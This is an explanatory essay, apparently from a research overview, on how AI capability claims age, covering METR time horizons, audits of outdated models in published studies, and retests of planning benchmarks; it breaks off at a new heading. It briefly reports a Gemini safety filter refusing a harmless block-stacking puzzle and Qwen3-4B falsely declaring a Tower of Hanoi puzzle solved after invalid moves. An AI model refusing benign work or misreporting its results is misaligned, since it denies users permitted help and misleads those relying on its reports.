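# Whether assessments of AI capability account for change over time

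## What it takes for an assessment of AI to account for change

An assessment of AI capability states what AI systems can or cannot do. Companies use such assessments to decide which work to hand over to AI, and governments use them to decide which risks need rules. The system assessed is usually a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models, and that group changes every few months. Much of the evidence about them comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. A benchmark score applies to the models tested on a certain date. It does not by itself show what next year's models will do, and much confusion about AI comes from writing as though it did.

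### The eight-hour claim

The most direct public evidence on the claim "AI cannot complete an eight-hour software task half the time" is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of estimates from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR estimates it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The eight hours in the claim are therefore hours of human work, and a model that succeeds is typically several times faster.

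When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, it was the best model METR had measured. METR (2026), in a January revision of its estimates, put the model's time horizon at 320 minutes, so the claim was true of it. The claim was also true of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which followed in December with a horizon of roughly six hours. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, so the claim was no longer true. It became false because a newer model had arrived about three months after Opus 4.5, not because anyone had found a mistake in the earlier finding.

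METR's central estimate passed eight hours in February 2026, with Opus 4.6, but the ability itself may have appeared earlier or later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, which already included eight hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 also included it, running from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) found that the Opus 4.6 estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when it left out the tasks whose texts are public. The claim would therefore have survived Opus 4.6 if METR had used only the private tasks.

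Later models settled the matter, at least on METR's tasks. By May 2026, METR's figure for the leading model had reached about 16 hours, the point beyond which METR called its measurements unreliable. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra now reaches about a human work week. That figure is second-hand, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of five for the claim to hold.

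The exact wording of the claim matters a great deal. "Half the time" matters because when METR first measured Opus 4.5, it managed tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The choice of "software task" matters too. OpenAI tracks how its agents do on research tasks assigned by its own staff. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in its November 2026 figures, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is below half, so the eight-hour claim still holds on that test.

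### Four kinds of statement

The same finding can appear in four forms, and they commit the writer to very different things.

| Kind of statement | The eight-hour claim in that form |
|---|---|
| Undated claim | AI cannot complete an eight-hour software task half the time. |
| Snapshot assessment | In January 2026 the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had an estimated 50% time horizon of 320 minutes on METR's tasks. |
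| Snapshot with a date for re-testing | The same sentence, plus: we will test again when the next frontier model comes out, and by 31 March at the latest. |
| Projection | If the horizon keeps doubling every 89 to 196 days, the best models will pass eight hours between mid-January and mid-March 2026. |

An undated claim that AI cannot do something is the hardest kind to support, and usually has the least evidence behind it. Taken literally, it covers every system anyone will ever build, so no test result can establish it. Supporting it would take an argument that the technology cannot do the thing in principle, or a reason to think nobody will build a system that can. An undated claim that AI can do something is easier to support because one success by one system is enough, but the reader still does not learn which system succeeded, how often it succeeds or at what cost.

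A snapshot assessment covers what named systems could do on a stated date, not what later systems can do. It needs the name of the model, the date, a description of the test and some measure of error. A snapshot of "the best" models must also include all the leading models, which is difficult. METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models with no estimate. Its data therefore support a claim about the best model METR had measured, but not quite a claim that no model could do better.

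An assessment can account for change mostly by naming the system it tested. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives a horizon of around 110 minutes for "current frontier AI models such as o3". "Current" was out of date within months, but a reader who knows that o3 is an OpenAI model from April 2025 can still use the sentence.

An assessment that sets a date for re-testing should also give a reason for that date, based mostly on how fast scores have been moving. The International AI Safety Report, a survey for policymakers backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 as an annual publication, but its editors published an interim update that October. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the update was needed because the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam,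 a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% over those months. Anyone relying on the January edition in September would have been quoting a badly outdated number, even though the source was careful. Instead of a fixed date, an assessment can use a trigger. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise decision-makers to name observable events that would force a reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. A trigger works only if somebody is watching for it, so a sensible assessment probably has both a trigger and a fixed date.

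A projection needs a trend model, which is a fitted rule that links the measure to time or resources. It also needs the period the data covers and a reason to expect the rule to keep holding. The projection in the table goes from 320 minutes to eight hours, a 1.5-fold increase, or about 0.58 of a doubling. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. At those rates, the measure would reach eight hours between 52 and 115 days after late November. Opus 4.6 arrived within that range. One success over so short a span is a weak test, and the two rates would give very different projections over two years.

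Estimates of the rate of change also depend on when they are made. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of Anthropic's internal data, which found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

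A good projection includes what would change the rate of growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, put growth at about ten-fold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Faisal relays a doubling time of 3.6 months for November, which is also ten-fold growth a year. So the slowdown had not appeared by November, though the prediction also covers 2027.

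### Why a measured result changes

A score can change because a new model was tested, as with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Two other things can change it even when the model stays the same.

The testers may get more out of the model through better elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and computing budget they use to draw out what it can do. METR, for example, tries each new model on a small practice set before the real test and picks a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. When METR moved from one testing system to another, it made a rare like-for-like comparison by running five models on the same tasks in both. OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes in the old system to 78 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Most of that could be noise. Only o3 and the older GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference, and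 on the revised set of tasks the gap for o3 shrank to three minutes (116 against 119). Elicitation made a modest difference between these two competent set-ups from the same organisation, but that is no reason to assume the difference stays modest when a study gives a model no tools at all.

The test can also change. In the same revision, METR went from 170 tasks to 228, dropping some flawed ones and adding long ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. These shifts are large enough to distort a trend. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones, but comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one would give 2.3. Changes to the analysis can also alter results. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and its estimates for recent models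 dropped by up to 20%.

Faulty questions have the same effect. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, after researchers removed the 8.8% of items that they judged invalid. Its score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%, but removing those items could have raised it to 88.7% at most, so something else must also have changed. Still, a ranking that depends this heavily on the state of the answer key is weak evidence about the models.

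When an assessment uses records from ordinary work, the tasks it covers can change without anyone deciding to change the test. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the models different tasks as the models improved. The rise from 13% to 35% understates the gain if staff moved on to harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned which tasks to avoid.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to treat a present limit as permanent. The eight-hour claim is a mild case, because the horizon was already close to eight hours and rising. The error is tempting because some limits do last. Looking back over 30 months in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick finds that AI is still quite bad at long-form writing but went from terrible to superhuman at mathematics. A test at the start of that period would have shown AI to be weak at both, and the tester could not have told from the results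 which weakness would persist.

The other error is to assume growth that nobody has shown. One version is to expect the measure itself to rise faster than it does. Greenblatt had seen "reasonably compelling arguments" for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and models reached eight hours half a year later than the August date.

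In the second version, the measure rises as expected and the writer assumes that the gain carries over to other work. Naam's November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark extrapolations with records from inside AI companies. At 80% success, he finds task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI (after an adjustment in the models' favour), and the extrapolations are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a capable person new to the project, and someone who knows the field may work up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the extrapolations are three or four times too long. I still would not call the charts "wrong" on this evidence, and Naam qualifies the claim himself by allowing that they may be correct about the benchmark.

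Gary Marcus made a related complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that nobody knows whether the curve will keep going. It did keep going for the next six months, but his points about reliability and other kinds of work have held up better. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before.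 Quoting the failure without the improvement invites the first error, and the reverse invites the second.

A snapshot avoids both errors if it is dated and read as a snapshot. Truong and colleagues warn that for a system that keeps changing, a single estimate of ability "is stale by the time it is reported". This is a problem for readers who want to know about today, but it doesn't make the estimate false. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on METR's tasks, and later models can't change that result, though a better test might. An estimate becomes misleading when someone drops the date and replaces the model's name with "AI".

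Five questions bring the missing parts back:

1. Which system did the testers use? The answer should be a model and version, and a claim about the best models should also say which ones went untested.
2. When did they test it? The publication date can be much later.
3. How did they test it? This covers the tasks, the success rate that counts as "can", and the elicitation.
4. What does the writer assume about later systems? "Nothing" is a perfectly good answer, and so is a stated growth rate with a reason behind it. An assessment in the present tense with no date usually assumes no change.
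5. When will somebody check again, and what event would make them check sooner?

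## Finding out which systems a study tested and how old they were

The models in a study of AI are usually some months old by the time it is published. Readers can work out how old if the study gives the model names and the test date, but many studies do not. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes a typical delay. Researchers at Oxford University found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked their questions. The participants had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. By the time Axios covered the finding, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

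### Reading a single study

1. Find the model and its exact version. The methods section is the likeliest place, and the most useful form is the provider's own identifier, such as gpt-5.4-mini. "ChatGPT" is a product that has run on many models, so the name alone does not identify one.
2. Find the date of the test. The publication date is no substitute, and neither is the date when the model's training data ends. If the authors give no test date, the test must still fall between the model's release and the paper's submission, which at least gives a range.
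3. Find the elicitation settings, including whether the model's reasoning mode (extra computation before it answers) was on and how many times the researchers ran each question.
4. Look up the best model that anyone could use on the test date, and the best one from the same developer.
5. Compare the abstract with what you have found. If the researchers tested one model without tools and the abstract draws a conclusion about "AI", narrow the claim before relying on it.

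The Oxford study tested GPT-4o, which came out on 13 May 2024, so the testing can't have happened before then. If the researchers ran the study that summer, they used a model at or near the frontier, and it aged during data analysis and peer review. If they ran it in late 2025, they chose a model that was already old. Readers can't tell which happened from the publication date alone.

### An audit of 18,574 papers

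In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) followed much the same steps for a large part of the research literature. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidate records. They admitted 18,574, each of which reported a quantitative test of at least one named model on an applied task. The audit focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to record from the titles and abstracts which models each paper tested and how it worded its conclusions. They also used it to process the full text of the 4,766 papers they could get in full.

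They then measured how far each paper's model was behind the best model available on the test date. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. If a paper tested several models, they counted the strongest.

The median gap across the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points, or 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The gap widened by 4.07 points with each publication year. About one paper in six tested the best model available at the time. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated a test date.

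They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts generalise to "AI" or to language models as a class, and that the odds of this rose by 23% a year. The percentage would be 50.2% using one human coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's. It also gives equal weight to conclusions about "AI" based on a broad panel of frontier models and those based on a single weak model.

A study can fall behind in three ways. The simplest is temporal lag, which occurs when researchers test a model from an earlier generation. The audit found 983 papers from 2025 and 2026 whose strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older. The median gap for these papers was 29.35 points.

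Tier lag arises when researchers test a weaker model although its developer already offers a stronger one of about the same age. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so a study of Sonnet could test a current model that was still well short of the frontier. The median tier lag was 12.63 points, but a paper entered the calculation only if such a stronger model existed, which guarantees a positive result. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are also exactly 12.63 points apart, so that pair probably sets the median. On another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, the median tier lag was zero.

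The third problem is missing settings. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was on. To illustrate the effect of settings, Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that nine successive downgrades would lower a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and those steps also change the model version. The calculation also assumes that each setting acts independently of the others. It shows that settings can matter a lot, but it isn't a sound basis for correcting a score.

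The authors also expected to find weaker models in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones. They found no such difference (the estimate was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20). So the audit does not support the suspicion that researchers reach negative conclusions about AI by picking unusually weak models.

### Turning points into months

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At that pace, a rise of 10.45 points takes about eight to nine months. Gringras and Salahshoor use a slower rate of 12.5 points a year for March 2023 to April 2026, at which the same rise would take ten months.

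The conversion gives the time since the best model had the tested model's score. This is not the same as the tested model's age, because a small, cheap model can be most of a year behind the best model on the day it is released. The conversion is also less reliable for papers from 2023, when the best models were improving more slowly, so the same gap in scores represented more time.

The gap is measured only up to the test date, so a reader has to add the time that has passed since. If a paper with the median gap of eight to nine months came out 180 days after the test, the total is a little over two years for someone who reads it a year after publication.

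If researchers had kept using the same models, the gap would have widened as fast as the frontier rose, by about 12.5 points a year. It widened by 4.07 points a year, about a third of that rate, so researchers do move to newer models, but not quickly enough to keep up.

### How much depends on guessed dates

Most papers give no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays, and their main result depends heavily on the delay they assume.

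| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | In months, at 14 to 15 points a year | Widening per year (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 12 to 13 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 10 to 11 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (headline) | 10.45 | 8 to 9 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 6 to 7 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | about 3 | 1.83 |

A longer assumed delay moves the test back to when the best model was weaker, which shrinks the gap. The gap is positive and widening in every row, so the direction of the result is reliable, but its size is much less certain.

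The best check uses the 746 scored papers that state their test date. Their median gap is only 3.52 points, or about three months. One possible explanation is that most tests happened earlier than the 180-day rule assumes. Assuming a year's delay instead gives a similar figure, 3.83, but a year cannot be right for every paper because it would put the test before the model's release for 5,359 of them.

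The other explanation is that papers stating a date are not typical of the rest. In the first version of the audit, 28% of medical papers stated a date, compared with only 6% of coding papers. Methods sections could be checked for a date only in papers with an available full text, and those papers are disproportionately from 2023 and 2024. This matters because the median gap was 2.21 points for papers published in 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, and the published figures do not show how much each contributes. Quoting 10.45 without mentioning 3.52 would be wrong, but so would treating 3.52 as the corrected figure for the whole literature.

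The 180-day rule also affects comparisons within the audit. Journal papers were 12.63 points behind and arXiv preprints 2.91. Some of that difference is surely real, but preprints can appear within weeks of a test, so assuming a six-month delay makes their gap look smaller than it was.

The name "ChatGPT" causes a similar problem. It is the only name given for the main model in 1,897 of the scored papers, and the headline figure is based on reading it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If it instead means the best OpenAI model available in ChatGPT at the time, the median gap for the whole audit falls to 2.21 points. If every paper that uses the bare name is left out, the median gap is 7.49 points.

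Among 189 of these papers whose full text did identify the model, reading "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo overstated the gap in 119 and was right about it in the other 70. But the most generous reading often understates the gap, since 46 of 75 tests that took place after GPT-4o came out used an older model. The group of recent papers on GPT-3.5 or older is the most exposed to this problem, because only about a fifth of them use the name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.

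The coding of each paper's main model was also less reliable than the study's protocol required. Two human coders checked a sample, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement and the required minimum was 0.80. Under the protocol, the researchers should have stopped to re-validate the coding, but they did not. They did rerun the analysis with the strongest and the weakest model listed in each paper, which gave medians of 10.45 and 14.01, so this is a smaller worry than the dates.

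Anyone citing the audit should say which version they used. The first, from May 2026, reported a median gap of 10.85 points and a widening of 5.53 a year. It also attributed about a quarter of the gap to peer-review delays and the rest to causes such as cost, access and the choice of model. The current version, from September, drops that split, and Gringras and Salahshoor now say that subtracting a typical publishing delay from the gap cannot produce it. They were right to drop it, because the old calculation seems to have counted the delay twice. The gap is supposed to run only up to the test date, and the 180-day rule had already removed a publishing delay. The rows of the table do not provide the split either, since they only show results under different guesses about the same missing dates.

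### Medicine, where the measure is time

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measures evaluation lag, which is how long the newest model named in a study had been out when the study appeared. This avoids guessing test dates, but it means the lag combines the researchers' choice of model with the time they took to test it and publish.

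A lag could be computed for 5,775 of the 11,628 records collected from PubMed, the main index of medical research, for January 2023 to June 2026. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of that period to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) at the end.

Some of that rise would happen whatever researchers did. Once a developer stops releasing new versions of a model family, the family gets one quarter older every quarter. To measure the effect of researchers switching to newer families, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated what the lag would have been if the mix of families had stayed as it was in 2023. The mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter, reaching 10.92 quarters by mid-2026, whereas the actual lag grew by 0.329 per quarter. Switching therefore offset about 56% of the expected ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753). This fits the broader audit, where researchers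 were also moving to newer models but too slowly to keep up.

The lag is less precise than it looks, and it can be too long or too short. The method detects model families in titles and abstracts, then assumes that each study used the newest release in the family available at publication. A study of GPT-4o published in early 2026 would be counted as a study of GPT-4.1, so its lag would be recorded as three quarters instead of seven.

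Other rules make studies look older than they were. The method counts every mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, whose last release in the table was in early 2023. As printed, the search pattern for GPT-4 also misses the common spelling "ChatGPT-4", which the GPT-3.5 pattern matches. The 2,070 records under GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT have a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, so these rules could raise the average lag considerably.

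Bin Tareaf and colleagues compiled the list of release dates by hand. It stops at the end of 2025, so it overstates the lag for any 2026 paper on a 2026 model. It also lists Kimi as discontinued since 2023, although its developer was still releasing new versions in 2026. Such dates are easy to get wrong. Axios, for example, dates Llama 4 to 2024, but it came out in the second quarter of 2025. Bin Tareaf and colleagues call the list the part of their study most open to challenge, and they publish all of it. When they keep only the studies that name a model family with releases in 2024 or later, the lag still widens, by 0.237 quarters per quarter.

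They found that randomised trials, the kind of study that doctors and regulators trust most, evaluated models 4.62 quarters older than other empirical studies did, after adjustment for publication date. That figure compares medians. A regression on means gave a difference of 1.57 quarters, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 36 (62%) had tested a discontinued model family. The share for preprints was 16%.

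Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials, because the difference disappears among studies of model families still in development, where trials were only 0.02 quarters behind. That comparison includes only 22 trials, and they acknowledge that it could miss a modest effect of slow research.

A more serious problem is that the comparison does not distinguish slow research from fast within a model family. The method assumes each study used the family's newest release, so a trial that spent two years on the original GPT-4 gets the same lag as a quick study of GPT-4.1 published in the same quarter. A family is also classed as discontinued based on its status in 2026. A team that designed a trial around ChatGPT in early 2023 chose a product that was current at the time, and by the paper's estimate a trial takes one to two years from design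 to publication. Slow trials could therefore account for a good part of the 62%. Some of those trials may not have used GPT-3.5 at all, since half of the 58 gave no version or other identifying detail.

There is fairly good evidence that trials tend to report on older models, but the reason is still unclear, and the remedy depends on it. If researchers are choosing old models, they can choose newer ones when they register the trial. If the trials are slow, it would help more to design them so that the team can replace the model partway through, as the authors also suggest.

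### When an older model is the right one to test

Gringras and Salahshoor write that a finding isn't less true because the model tested was behind the frontier, and neither study shows that any particular finding is wrong. Somebody has to run the test again to learn whether a result for GPT-4o also holds for a newer model.

The frontier may also be the wrong comparison for readers who use smaller models. A frontier model set to a high level of reasoning can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token (the unit of text by which providers charge) as a smaller model from the same company. A hospital that runs the smaller model needs a study of that model, even if it scores ten ECI points below the frontier.

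Gringras and Salahshoor had also planned to measure the gap against affordable models, defined as those that cost at most ten times as much as the cheapest basic model on the test date. They never ran the analysis because they lacked historical prices. Their 10.45-point figure therefore measures how far research is behind the best models, and nobody has shown the gap for the models people actually use.

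This is a good defence of testing cheap models but a weaker one of testing old models, because a buyer can often get a newer model that is also cheap. The defence can still apply to old models in some cases. In the medical study, "discontinued" means only that the developer has stopped releasing new versions, and an organisation may well still be running the last one.

There is also a case for slow research. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that she wants peer-reviewed studies because the only checks on AI development are internal to the companies. A reader who dismisses every study of a superseded model will be left mostly with what developers publish about their own products.

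This makes it more important for authors to say which systems they tested and which systems their conclusion covers. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items: the exact model version, the kind of capability it makes a claim about, and the reasoning mode if the model has one. They estimate that reporting these items takes about two sentences in a methods section. Under the second requirement, researchers who tested gpt-5.4-mini could present their results as evidence about models in everyday use, but not about the frontier.

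The checklist includes the test date, but not among the three items whose omission is grounds for rejection. A companion document does reject studies that omit it, and the two documents still differ on this point. The companion document's rule is better because different guesses about missing dates change the audit's own median from 3.83 points to 14.84.

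## Testing negative findings again on newer systems

Repeating a test on a newer model is easy if the test is a set of puzzles that a program can mark, but much harder if it involves people at work. METR had serious problems when it repeated a trial with software developers.

### How to run the test again

A retest of a negative finding should start with the original items, the original scoring rule and a current model. It should also include the old model if the developer still offers it. If the old model no longer gets its published score, something else in the set-up has changed, and the new model's score can't be compared with the published one.

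A retest works best with two runs, one using the original prompt, even if it looks clumsy, and the other using the best available elicitation. The first run isolates the effect of changing the model, and the second better shows what the new model can do. Sometimes the original format doesn't suit the new model. For *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on planning problems and had to modify the format because the model did not always follow strict formatting rules. Under the old format, they would have counted some formatting errors as planning errors.

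Reading the failed answers also helps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), by the same group, includes a case in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no plan because a safety filter stopped it. The filter had flagged a medium probability of dangerous content in a puzzle about stacking blocks. That is a real failure for a user, but it isn't evidence about whether the model can plan.

The next step is to test the newer model on fresh variants of the original items. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include published test items, so a newer model can score well by remembering the answers. A good variant changes whatever the model could have memorised, such as names, numbers or starting positions, and keeps the difficulty the same. If the score drops sharply, the model may have memorised the original answers, or the variants may be harder. Trying the variants on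 people or on a conventional solving program helps to check whether they are harder.

The number of items matters most when the original score was zero. If a model fails all 20 items, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), so a later model that solves two of the 20 has not clearly improved on it. If a model fails all 600 items, the upper limit is about 0.5%.

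The tester can then sort the result, preferably using a pass mark chosen before seeing the new scores:

- The claim is reversed if the newer model passes both the original items and the variants.
- It is partly reversed if the model passes only some versions of the task, or passes only with help that the original test did not allow.
- It is still standing if the model fails even with good elicitation.

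A claim that nobody has tested again belongs in none of these groups. It is just old.

### Blocksworld and its disguised variant

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues included it in *PlanBench* (2022), a planning benchmark. They also wrote a disguised variant called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps every rule but replaces the vocabulary.

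| Term in the disguised variant | Meaning in ordinary Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Attack | Pick up a block from the table |
| Succumb | Put the block down on the table |
| Overcome | Stack the block on another |
| Feast | Take the block off another |
| Province | The block has nothing on top of it |
| Planet | The block is on the table |
| Harmony | The hand is empty |
| Pain | The hand is holding the block |
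| Craves | The block is on top of another |

In the disguised variant, a player can "attack" an object only if Province and Planet are true of it and there is Harmony. In ordinary language, this means a hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. A program that plans from the rules alone would do equally well on both versions, so any gap between the scores shows how much a model relies on familiar words.

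Language models before o1 solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems, and none when the researchers randomised the disguise. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* gives the results for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems, which had three to five blocks and needed plans of two to 16 steps. It solved 52.8% of the disguised problems and 37.3% of the randomised ones.

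The claim that language models can't solve short Blocksworld problems is therefore reversed. The broader claim, that they can't plan from unfamiliar rules, is only partly reversed, because changing the words lowered o1-preview's score by 45 percentage points. Its score also fell in a second planning domain with more possible moves at each step, where it solved 94% of 200 problems but only 52% of the disguised ones.

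The further drop of 15.5 points with a randomised disguise is harder to interpret. The original disguise had been public since 2022, so o1-preview may have seen it in training. The randomised terms may also be harder to keep track of than English words, and the scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations. One test is to have the model translate a disguised problem back into ordinary Blocksworld before solving it, which the researchers wrote a prompt for. If the score then recovers, the vocabulary was the obstacle.

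The researchers also tested o1-preview on 110 harder Blocksworld problems with no disguise, and its score fell quickly as the problems grew longer. The amount of reasoning it produced did not track the number of positions a search would have to examine. This suggests that the model wasn't searching systematically, though it could have been using a method that needs less search.

All of these scores are from 2024, so they now need testing again themselves.

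### The "Illusion of Thinking" puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a stronger claim in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, made the puzzles harder by adding pieces, and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

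As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts, the models made correct moves at first, but beyond about eight disks they broke rules, repeated positions or gave invalid sequences. They also wrote less when a puzzle was too hard for them. The Apple group took this as a sign that the models lacked robust reasoning. Critics blamed the test's format, which required the models to write out every move.

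Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 255 for eight. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would solve the seven-disk puzzle 28% of the time (0.99^127) and the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time (0.99^255). Its accuracy on whole puzzles would fall sharply even though it was no worse at choosing any single move.

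The Apple group tested one version of this objection, which was that the failures came from sampling, the randomness in how a model picks each word. They ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with sampling turned off, and it still collapsed on every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, it failed at eight disks without sampling, but with sampling it got 18.2% right at eight and collapsed at nine. This rules out sampling as the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes over a long answer when its choices are not random.

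The better evidence comes from River Crossing, where performance collapsed at a puzzle size that needs only 11 moves. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would finish that puzzle about 90% of the time, so occasional slips can't explain the failure.

The same experiment also suggests that the point of collapse is not a fixed limit. On the Blocks World puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks with sampling turned off and at 30 with it turned on.

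*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a different test. The critics asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves. They report "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens. The full list of 32,767 moves would not fit within 5,000 tokens.

The critics call this test preliminary, and their conclusion that it demonstrates "intact reasoning capabilities" goes too far. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. A better test would start from an unusual but legal position or change one of the rules, so that the textbook program no longer works.

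A stronger point is that the number of moves a puzzle needs is a poor measure of its difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but each is easy to choose, whereas other puzzles need fewer moves and much more search. A model could therefore make over 100 correct Hanoi moves and still fail a short planning problem. That would explain the River Crossing result, but the failure would still show a limit on what the model can do.

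The dispute is mostly about what counts as solving the puzzle. The models could already solve 15 disks in 2025 if a working program counts, but if the answer must be a full list of moves, the finding still holds for the models the Apple group tested. Neither result came from a newer generation of models, so the exchange can't show whether later models have overcome the limit.

A later failure by a weak model doesn't settle whether an earlier negative finding still holds. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark designed to resist memorised answers, includes an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model running without extended reasoning. At move 23, the model tried to put disk 5 on the smaller disk 3, which the rules forbid. It continued with invalid moves until move 63, then reported the puzzle as solved, although a solution needs 127 moves. This result is more recent than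 the Apple paper, but it provides very little evidence about the frontier models of the time.

### METR's trials with software developers

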